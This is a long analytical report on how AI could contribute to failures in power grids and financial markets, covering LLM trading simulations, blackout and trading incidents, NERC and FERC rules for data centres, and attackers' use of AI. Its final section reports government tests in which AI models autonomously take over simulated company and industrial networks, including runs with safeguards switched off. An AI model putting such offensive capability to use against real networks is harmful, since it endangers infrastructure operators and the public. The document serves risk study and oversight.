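Some of the disagreement comes from treating all AI as one thing. A finding about Q-learning is weak evidence about language models, and language models also differ from one another. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, most models predicted prices better than people did, but their ability to forecast rationally varied widely. The two bubble studies also appeared more than a year apart, and the models changed in that time.

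An AI agent's instructions can affect its behavior as much as the choice of model. Hansen and Lee got more herding when they asked agents to maximize profit, and *Dissecting AI Trading* found that prompts could change its traders' habits. In *Ex Machina*, removing all mention of a fund or investors from the problem led to fewer redemptions. Anand and colleagues suspect that financial wording makes language models more cautious, though they did not test this.

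Dartmouth's *How an AI Human Simulator Can Help Build a Smarter, More Reliable Power Systems* describes a simulated electricity market in which language models play households with different personalities and decide each day whether to charge or discharge a home battery. After a simulated blackout, the model playing someone with a PhD kept selling power for profit, while the one playing a grandmother saved it for emergencies. The models made similar, nearly optimal choices in a simple market but differed more in a volatile one. This shows that one sentence about a customer's priorities can change how an agent responds to an emergency, although the simulation is meant to predict people's behaviour and is not direct evidence about AI that controls batteries.

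The results also depend on the rules of the market. Private information helped the language models in *Ex Machina* to coordinate, but noisy private information made the trial-and-error learners redeem more. Experiments also test different behaviors. A model can resist copying other traders in a herding test and still expect prices to keep rising in a bubble test, because it can ignore other traders' decisions and still be influenced by the price.

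### From simulations to live systems

Hansen and Lee's experiment may be the hardest to apply to real markets, even though it compares AI with people. In a herding experiment, each trader's hint normally contains separate information, so following it makes trades more varied. Real AI agents may get their "private" signals from the same news feed or model. If each follows its own signal, they can all sell at once without copying each other.

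Language models may also do well because the problems look familiar. In *Ex Machina*, some of them recognised the fund problem with private estimates as a standard one from game theory and applied the textbook solution. For the simpler version of the problem, the results with rewritten prompts suggest that the models were not just reciting an answer. But investors in a real panic have no payoff formula, and they often don't know how many others might redeem or what the fund's assets would fetch.

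The simulated markets also leave out much of what spreads a crisis. The fund's investors, for instance, have no lenders who can demand more margin, and they all face a single decision about one fund. *Dissecting AI Trading* leaves open whether its results hold when people and AI trade together, and Anand and colleagues have not yet mixed trial-and-error learners with language models. Real markets contain people and both kinds of AI. A few bargain-hunting humans might stop a fall that AI agents alone would continue, or trend-following humans might make it worse.

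In Project Logos, the Bank of England and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, are studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets. Portfolio managers make repeated decisions across many assets, so this setting is closer to the fire-sale problem than a single choice about one fund is. Such a project would need to change the model, the instructions and the market rules one at a time to resolve the conflicts above.

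The gap is wider for grids. The RAND game doesn't model power lines, and Mylonas and colleagues' test doesn't model voltages, so it could not detect the overvoltage cascades described earlier. Zhang and colleagues simulate voltage and generator motion, but their agents only advise on studies and don't control equipment. The benchmarks are more useful for deciding whether to trust a model with an engineering study than for predicting how a grid with many AI agents would behave.

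The mechanisms are more likely to carry over to real markets than the percentages. A firm that trains a trading program by trial and error can check whether a few bad losses have stopped the program from ever trying a good option again, and can change its training before using it with real money. A supervisor has a harder job, because the likely type of failure depends on the type of AI that investors use, and few authorities collect that information. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators require firms to report the types of AI they use and how they trained them.

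## Incidents in power systems

No official investigation appears to have blamed a blackout on a decision by an AI system. The inquiries into the blackouts described below point to overgrown trees, failed alarms, relay settings and poor voltage control. This is only mildly reassuring, because the AI tools in control rooms mostly advise people, so few have had the chance to cause a blackout. An investigator might also record a bad AI forecast simply as a forecast error, and many smaller incidents never become public.

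Past incidents still show how the later steps of an AI accident might go, because a breaker opens the same way whether a person, a virus or a learned controller sent the command.

### Ohio, 2003: alarms that stopped

On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed at 2:14 p.m., according to the official US-Canadian inquiry. Operators did not know it had failed, and without warnings, nothing seemed wrong. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped, although all three were within their emergency limits.

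The regional coordinator, MISO, might have noticed, but its state estimator was not working for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst who had fixed a data problem forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on.

The inquiry concluded that by 3:46 only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, but nobody did this. The Sammis-Star line tripped at 4:06, and within minutes about 50 million people had lost power, with 61,800 megawatts of demand affected. For more than an hour and a half before this fast cascade, people could have acted if they had known what was happening.

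FirstEnergy's alarm program was conventional software with a bug. An AI tool that sorts or summarises alarms could leave operators just as unaware, and its failure might be harder to notice. FirstEnergy's alarms stopped completely, and other utilities and customers eventually phoned to report problems that the operators' screens did not show. A filter that wrongly hid one alarm in a hundred would still display the rest, so operators would have less reason to suspect a fault.

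### Spain and Portugal, 2025: a collapse in seconds

The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025, left much less time to respond. At 12:32:57, a transformer in the province of Granada tripped and disconnected about 355 megawatts of generation. More plants tripped over the next 20 seconds, raising the total loss above 2,000 megawatts. By 12:33:24, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal had collapsed. The main mechanism was the overvoltage cascade described earlier. The Spanish government's inquiry found no sign of a cyber-attack.

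No control-room operator could have stopped the collapse in those 27 seconds. Any AI meant to help at that stage would have to act without approval. Its owners could not check its decisions during the emergency, so they would have to trust it beforehand.

Operators did have time to act in the preceding half hour, when power and frequency swung back and forth across the grid during two periods of oscillation. They reduced the oscillations partly by reconnecting lines and changing how power flowed to France, but these steps also raised voltage. An AI advisory tool trained only to damp oscillations might well have recommended the same steps, which is a good reason to test such a tool for its effects on the whole grid.

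### Attacks in Ukraine and Poland

Just before midnight on December 17, 2016, malware opened circuit breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. The city lost about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of its demand at the time, and engineers restored power in just over an hour. The malware, which the security company ESET named Industroyer, could send valid commands in the standard communication protocols that substation equipment uses, so the equipment carried them out.

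Most of the public detail comes from the security companies ESET and Dragos, not from a published official inquiry. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Dragos later argued that the attackers had also tried, unsuccessfully, to disable protective relays so that the grid would be exposed to physical damage when engineers restored power.

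Industroyer used no AI, and people chose its commands and start time in advance. The attack shows that software with access to a substation can cause a blackout without breaking any equipment. The attackers had to get a lot right beforehand, including the details of that particular substation. AI might reduce that work, as the later section on attackers' capabilities discusses.

CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, reported that the attack on the country on December 29, 2025, reached more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. At the farms, the attackers got in through internet-facing security devices that did not require a second login step, and found control equipment that still had its default passwords. They then damaged the software of the devices that connect each farm to the grid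 operator.

The farms kept generating and the heating plant kept running, but the operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. An outside estimate put the farms' combined capacity at about 1,200 megawatts. CERT Polska judged that the grid would have remained stable even if all of them had stopped. The attack therefore exposed a weakness but did not show how that weakness could start a cascade. An attack on more sites, or on a grid with less inertia, might have been more disruptive.

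CERT Polska suspected that a language model had written part of a data-wiping program the attackers used at the manufacturing company. Default passwords mattered much more to the result than this suspected use of AI. The same passwords would also expose any AI that a company later put in charge of its farms.

### Data centres that leave the grid

AI's clearest effect on grids so far comes from the electricity it uses. A data centre's power controls can disconnect hundreds of megawatts of load from the grid in a fraction of a second, although the AI running inside makes no decisions about the grid.

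At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the official review, gives the location only as the eastern grid. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, places the failure in the zone of the Virginia utility Dominion. Because many faults are temporary, the line's automatic controls tried several times to switch it back on, but the short circuit was still there each time.

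Nearby voltage therefore dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. No dip lasted longer than 0.066 seconds, and the line's protection worked correctly each time. Even so, data-centre demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts.

NERC found that no utility equipment had disconnected these customers. Data centres keep batteries or flywheels ready to power their computers during a disturbance, and a battery system normally returns to grid power as soon as voltage recovers. But some sites also count voltage dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. In this case the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. If the line's controls had stopped after one attempt to reconnect the line, there would have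 been only two dips, and most of that demand might have stayed on the grid.

The consequences were mild. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7 per cent above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitors, which support voltage. The eastern grid is very large, however, and the same loss would raise frequency much faster on a grid with little inertia.

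Another loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in the same zone on February 17, 2025. The largest so far came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service and data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect as well. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, nearly 4 per cent. Operators quickly told power stations to produce less and brought the area control error back within its limit in nine minutes, while NERC's standard allows 30.

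These figures are preliminary. The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, but total load fell by 3,779, and PJM (2026) later put the transfer at nearly 3,900. The second wave matters more than the exact total. In 2024, the data centres reacted to the faults on the line, whereas in 2026 some also reacted to other data centres, in a cascade that stopped after one step.

The incident also exposed a gap in how planners apply the N-1 rule. A planner who simulated the loss of that line but assumed that customers would stay connected would have missed the larger disturbance. The data centres could disconnect at the same time even if they had different owners and no shared computer network, because their controls responded to the same voltage.

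None of these accounts gives the share of the lost load that was running AI rather than websites, storage or other work. The problem is not unique to AI. NERC (2026) has also reviewed similar losses at cryptocurrency mines, and some events in Texas involved oil and gas sites, according to conference slides published by NERC (2026). The growth of AI makes such losses larger mainly by adding many big data centres.

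PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said that the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. He compared them with wind and solar plants, whose electronics used to disconnect during minor disturbances for much the same reason. PJM and its members agreed voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019. Better settings can solve part of the problem for data centres too, but their owners have a reason to be cautious, because moving to backup power protects expensive computers while the harm from disconnecting falls mostly on the grid.

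### Power swings from AI training

Training a large AI model can disturb the grid even when no line has a fault. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together, sometimes about once a second. If a 500-megawatt site used 40 per cent less power during each pause, its demand would swing by 200 megawatts. Batteries can smooth these swings. Software can too, for example by giving the chips pointless work during the pauses, but that wastes electricity.

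The frequency of a load's fluctuations matters as well as their size. Generators in different parts of a grid can swing slowly against one another, and a load that rises and falls at the same frequency can make those swings grow. The two oscillations before the Iberian blackout had periods of roughly 1.7 and 5 seconds. No inquiry connected them with data centres, but they show that large grids can oscillate slowly enough for a computing load to match.

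NERC considers fluctuations from AI training a "high impact" risk, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the organisation observed both large load reductions and significant oscillations, which happened within seconds and left little or no time to respond. No public account links such fluctuations to a blackout, and the evidence for them is weaker than for sudden disconnections, whose timing and size in megawatts have been measured.

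### NERC's alert of May 2026

NERC first asked utilities what they were doing about these loads in *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (2025), an alert at the second of NERC's three levels. By then, it had analysed several events in which demand unexpectedly fell by more than 1,000 megawatts. In a paper on the next alert, NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted these losses.

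The companies' answers were poor. Slides by EPRI, an American electricity research institute, list the main gaps that NERC found. Companies had no specific procedures for modelling large loads or testing them before they started up, and did not coordinate protection settings for these loads. Some were waiting for their regional grid operator to act.

SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC reviewed 33,282 megawatts of operating data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of it, about 25,504 megawatts, would behave in a disturbance. Planners therefore had no sound basis for saying how much of that load would disconnect. The finding does not imply that all of it would, especially at the same moment, since the sites are spread over a continent.

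On May 4, 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It was only the third of its kind in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). A "computational load" is the demand of computing equipment, whether for AI, cryptocurrency or ordinary data services. The alert sets out seven actions for grid companies:

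| Action | What it involves |
|---|---|
| 1. Better models | Collect each site's size, use, protection settings and fastest change in demand, and model its computers separately from its cooling |
| 2. Wider studies | Find areas that could become unstable, and include the loss of many data centres in simulations |
| 3. Reviews after changes | Study a site again if it grows, changes its settings or converts to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training |
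| 4. Tests before operation | Check the model against the finished site and, if possible, raise and lower the voltage by 10 per cent with the computers running |
| 5. Protection | Correct weaknesses on the grid side, and work with data centres to keep them connected during brief faults |
| 6. Recording | Install devices that record how sites respond to disturbances |
| 7. Communication | Set up direct contact with data centres, and give them instructions in time to prevent emergencies |

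NERC calls these actions "essential", but they are not compulsory, and companies face no penalty for not taking them. The alert went to grid companies, which had to acknowledge it by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3. It did not go to data centres, which were not subject to NERC's standards.

The fifth action only weakly addresses load reductions that customers start themselves, as the Virginia data centres did. Its strictest requirement covers customers cut off by the grid and excludes these reductions. For these, NERC asks companies only to coordinate improvements with data centres "where possible", up to the limits of their equipment.

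The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, replied that data centres can help the grid by encouraging new generation. But new power stations would not solve this problem, because the immediate danger after a mass disconnection is too much generation. The coalition's vice president of energy, Aaron Tinjum, said that NERC's guidance should reflect what data-centre equipment can and cannot do, and should not single out one industry. The oil and gas cases in Texas lend some support to his second point.

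As of early December, NERC did not appear to have published what companies reported in August. The answers will probably be more about plans than results. For most of the actions, companies had to say whether they were already doing the work, planned to do it or had no such plans, and those with plans could give dates as late as "beyond 2028". NERC also asked how much work each action would take, and the highest category was "cumbersome".

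### From advice to binding rules

On July 16, six days before the largest Virginia event, the federal regulator FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards. Meier (2026) reports in *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG* that NERC had to file the first standards by December 31 and a plan for further ones by March 1, 2027. Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026) point out in *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* that the order itself put no immediate requirements on data centres.

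NERC (2026) published three new draft standards in August and changes to two existing ones. The first covers connection studies and modelling data, the second operating data and communications, and the third protection settings and the recording of disturbances. NERC also proposed to register the owners and operators of large data centres, which would bring them under its rules for the first time.

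The August draft raised the proposed registration threshold from April's 20 megawatts to 50, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). The higher threshold spares smaller companies some work, but ten separate 40-megawatt sites with the same dip counter could still take 400 megawatts off the grid together.

In August, NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, cited the Virginia event in a letter urging the heads of power companies to help pass the standards on the first ballot. The standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), and NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

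This first set should give planners better information, but it contains no minimum requirement for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027, but some grid operators are moving sooner. Texas was already putting mandatory ride-through rules into effect in September, according to Casey Bell's *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (2026).

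PJM asked FERC on November 16 to approve its own ride-through rules for computing loads of 50 megawatts or more, to take effect on January 16, 2027. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. That is plausible given how the event unfolded, but nobody has yet tested the claim in a real disturbance. New sites would have to comply before they connect. Existing sites, which use about 10 gigawatts in PJM's region, would have at least a year to comply, so a similar event could happen before the rules fully apply.

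## Incidents in the financial system

The best-documented accidents in automated trading involved programs that followed fixed rules. The recent outages that stopped banks and exchanges came from ordinary faults at shared suppliers. There appears to be no public record of a language-model agent disrupting a major market. Machine learning has contributed to some large losses, but each was at a single company and developed over months rather than minutes.

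### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together and released their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

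Prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt, and there were fewer buy orders than usual. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

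Such a rule is sensible if high volume means that many people want to buy, but that afternoon resales raised the volume without bringing in anyone who would keep the contracts. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts and then began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The rule called for selling 9% of the number of contracts traded each minute, so if resales doubled that number from 50,000 to 100,000, the required sales would double from 4,500 to 9,000. As a result, the program sold faster as real buyers became scarcer.

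By 2:45, the waiting buy orders for E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price stopped falling and began to recover.

There was a separate crisis in individual shares. As the futures fell, firms that profit from price gaps between futures and shares sold shares. Many other firms' systems were set to stop trading after an extreme move so that staff could check for bad data. Each pause was prudent for the firm but removed buyers from the market, much as a relay protects a power plant by disconnecting it but weakens the grid. For some shares, the only orders left were placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to be used. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and some at $100,000. The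 exchanges cancelled these trades.

People still disagree about how much the large sale contributed to the crash. Waddell & Reed, which the press identified as the seller, denied that its trades had been disruptive, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The official figures partly support the company, because its program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the price turned and sold the rest during the recovery. But the regulators noted that the company had taken more than five hours to make a sale of similar size earlier that year, using staff and programs that took price into account. The economists Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues studied the trading records and concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse.

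In 2015, US authorities charged another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. He had used a program for spoofing, which means placing large orders to give a false impression of supply and cancelling them before anyone can accept. He later pleaded guilty. News Anyway reports that investigators never established whether he caused the crash or only contributed to the conditions for it. He had switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

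The selling program was fixed-rule automation, not AI. It followed a rule its users had set and did not learn. Anyone could have read that rule beforehand, but they could not have predicted from it how other firms' programs would respond.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because it unintentionally ran old software, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

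Knight's order router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test Power Peg again.

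In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched the old function on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. No one checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the reused setting started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customers had got their shares. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

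Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits and fell behind when volume was high.

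The technology team then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Returning to the previous version is a standard response to a bad software update, but here the previous version contained Power Peg, so the removal made things worse by starting Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC also found that Knight had responded too narrowly to an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty over the 2012 event, in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

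This was also fixed-rule automation. But a working limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the orders even if no one understood where they came from, and it would have worked the same way on orders from an AI agent.

### False news

In early April 2025, share prices were falling because of new US tariffs. Shortly after 10 a.m. on April 7, posts on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had said the president was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs. A television interviewer had asked Hassett about a pause that morning, and he had answered only that the president would decide. CNBC showed the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC.

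The S&P 500, which had been down by as much as 4.7 per cent that morning, was briefly up by 3.4 per cent. The White House called the report false, and the index lost the gain within minutes. CNBC acknowledged that it had broadcast unconfirmed information, and Reuters withdrew its story. Two days later, the president did announce a 90-day pause for most countries.

The timing, the size of the swing and the chain of human mistakes are known, but the role of automated trading is mostly a guess. Some firms run programs that read headlines and trade on them, and at least some of these programs probably reacted. But human traders also had good reason to buy, and no official inquiry has published a breakdown of who bought. CNBC said it was chasing the news behind market moves when it ran the banner, which suggests that some of the buying came before the broadcast. Nothing indicates that AI wrote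 the original claim.

In two earlier cases, false reports of explosions also moved prices. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion, close to 1 per cent, and recovered in minutes. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter, and the index dipped by about 0.3 per cent. Of the three incidents, this was the only one that probably involved AI, and it moved prices least. The headline that moved them most was about a decision investors were already waiting for, and it reached them through news organisations they trusted. AI can make fakes easier to produce and more convincing, but it does not by itself give them the backing of a trusted news organisation.

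### When a shared supplier fails

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches its customers' computers for intrusions. The update required 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20, and Windows computers that installed it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines would not restart until someone repaired them individually. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers.

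Some bank staff could not log in, and the London Stock Exchange's service for company announcements stopped temporarily, though the main exchanges kept trading. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, of which banks lost more than $1 billion. Falcon uses machine learning to spot attacks, but a conventional programming error caused the outage. The outage spread so widely because thousands of organisations had given one supplier deep access to their machines and accepted its updates at the same time.

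On the night of November 27, 2025, cooling failed at the CyrusOne data centre near Chicago that housed the trading systems of the exchange operator CME. The failure, which did not involve AI, stopped trading in futures on shares, oil, government bonds and many other assets for more than ten hours. CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because the first reports suggested that the outage would be short. Trading is light on the night of Thanksgiving, so the halt is weak evidence of what a similar failure would do during a panic.

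#### Google Cloud, October 20, 2026

The following year, a power supply fault took down part of Google Cloud in London. It began just after 7 a.m. and affected one of the London region's three zones, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026) gives the duration as 7 hours and 52 minutes.

The online bank Revolut was among the worst affected. For several hours its customers could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers, and the bank also listed 27 services in Singapore as partly unavailable. A source close to the matter blamed the Google outage, according to CNA's *Google Cloud services down in UK; banks and public sector report issues* (2026).

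The link is less certain for other banks. ITPro lists HSBC and several brands of Lloyds Banking Group among the banks whose customers had trouble that day. But Halifax, one of those brands, did not confirm any connection with Google, according to *Google Cloud outage triggers service disruptions across UK banks and websites* (The Indian Express, 2026). Customers' complaints to a tracking website can show when a service fails but don't identify the cause.

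Cloud companies offer several zones so that a customer can run a service in more than one and keep it running if any one of them fails, which resembles the N-1 rule. Public accounts don't make clear why this did not protect Revolut. One possibility is a hidden shared dependency, which is a common problem for firms. Scott Dawson, who heads the payments company DECTA in Britain, asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

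#### Microsoft, November 12, 2026

Three weeks later, Microsoft's email service Outlook, its Teams messaging service and its AI assistant Copilot failed in dozens of countries. The outage lasted more than 21 hours, according to Enikos' *Microsoft*, a Greek news article. Microsoft explained that many servers had unexpectedly become unavailable, so requests moved to the remaining servers and overloaded them. This is the same mechanism as in the example of three power lines that supply one city.

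Mahmoud Elkhodr, a computing lecturer at CQUniversity in Australia, suggested that automatic health checks might have taken working servers out of service by mistake. He presented this as an interpretation of Microsoft's public statements. Realitatea Financiară's *Microsoft își cere scuze pentru pana globală* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a recent network change that exposed a problem from an earlier upgrade, and ruled out both a cyber-attack and an AI error.

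Trading continued during the Microsoft outage, but checking and settling trades slowed down. Staff used telephones and WhatsApp, confirmations of completed trades piled up, and some banks in Singapore could not complete financing deals, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. In Taiwan, one financial firm reportedly had to cancel a scheduled bond repurchase, and in Thailand several large banks lost their email, according to Kapook's *อ่วม ไมโครซอฟท์ล่ม สะเทือนทั่วโลก* (2026). One of the Thai banks said its app, branches and cash machines still worked.

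People were using email as a critical system for settling trades, though hardly anyone would list it as one. The failure also affected OpenAI and Anthropic, which both reported problems connecting to Microsoft's services, so a bank that planned to fall back on AI tools might have found some of them unavailable too.

The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites the Google and Microsoft outages as examples of how disruption at one provider can affect many firms at once. It adds that growing use of AI deepens such dependencies and creates new ones. Neither outage appears to have led to a bank run or forced selling. The outages show that one fault can reach many institutions within minutes, but whether lost service can cause financial losses that spread remains untested at this scale.

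### Losses that involved machine learning

Zillow, an American property website, suffered one of the largest losses connected with a learned model. It used automated valuations, based partly on machine learning, to decide what to offer for homes that it planned to resell. In November 2021 it closed the business and wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for a single quarter, because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for. The loss arose partly because the model did not adjust quickly enough to a changing market, but managers had also raised offers above the model's figures to buy more homes, according to the Wall Street Journal.

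Between 2021 and 2023, a researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma changed settings in more than a dozen trading models without permission. Prosecutors alleged that he increased his pay by making models that largely duplicated existing ones look new. Some client funds earned more because of the changes, while others lost a total of $165 million, which the firm repaid. Two Sigma also paid $90 million in penalties, partly because staff had known for years that too many people could alter the models. These were statistical models, not language models, but the case shows that similarity between models can be hidden even in a firm that is trying to avoid it.

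Documented losses from language-model agents are tiny by comparison. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures with real money. After about two weeks, four had lost money. OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost about 63 per cent, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained 22 per cent. A single short run with borrowed money is weak evidence of which model trades better, and the sums were far too small to affect prices.

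In February 2026, a stranger asked Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency agent built by an OpenAI employee, for a few hundred dollars. The agent sent its entire holding of one token, worth about $250,000 on paper, according to press reports. It had apparently lost its record of what it owned after a restart. As in the Knight incident, the software no longer kept track of its own position, and nothing else capped the amount.

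Officials have attributed recent market falls to older causes. The Bank of England's committee found that sales by indebted hedge funds had worsened a drop in AI companies' shares after the US midterm elections in November 2026. It also cited South Korea, where leveraged exchange-traded funds had amplified falls. These funds promise a multiple of an index's daily return, so when prices fall, a fixed rule requires them to sell to get back to that multiple.

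### What the record can miss

Companies rarely publish near misses. Knight's test-data accident cost nearly $7.5 million, and the details became public because investigators came in after a much bigger accident. A trading desk that stops a faulty AI agent after losing $200,000 has no obvious reason to tell anyone outside the firm. If an AI model makes bad trades for six months, the loss may look like an ordinary bad half-year in the accounts.

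Better reporting should help with outages first. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2026), published in March, sets rules for how the payment systems, clearing houses and similar bodies it supervises should consistently report operational incidents and their outside suppliers. These reports will not necessarily show whether AI contributed to an incident, which supervisors already have trouble identifying.

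The absence of a large AI trading accident is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because few firms let agents trade. In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) concluded that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that posed a risk to the whole system, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*. Suppose 100 firms each ran a trading agent for a year without a serious accident. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 accidents per 100 firms a year. This limit assumes that the agents fail independently. If they all used the same model, the year would provide closer to one independent observation than 100, so the true rate could be even higher.

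The older cases are also an imperfect guide to AI accidents. The program in the Flash Crash could only sell, at a rate set by one formula. An agent that reads prices and news might detect that buyers had disappeared and stop selling, which would have helped that afternoon. It might also act on a false headline, which the Flash Crash program could not do because it didn't read news. Language models usually take seconds to make a decision, while high-frequency programs take far less than a thousandth of a second. For now, language models may therefore do more damage by writing or adjusting fast trading programs than by trading themselves. In that case, an investigator who examined only the program that sent the orders would find ordinary code and could miss the model's role.

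## AI used by attackers: capability tests and recorded intrusions

In controlled tests, the best AI models can take over a small simulated company network without human help. In recorded intrusions, attackers with AI tools have stolen bank customers' data and tried to reach a water utility's control system, but there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of them cutting off power, water or payments.

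### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated networks that contain deliberate weaknesses. One represents a company with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another represents an industrial control system and has seven steps.

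In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10. By August, four publicly released models had taken over the network at least once, and the best two had succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). Developers have since released stronger models, so current success rates are probably higher.

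Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, but an ordinary customer would face those safeguards.

The simulations are also easier than a real attack on a well-run company. They have no defenders or security tools, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and the designers made sure that a route to the end exists. If a real company had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, a model that always succeeded on the undefended network would succeed about 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²). AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

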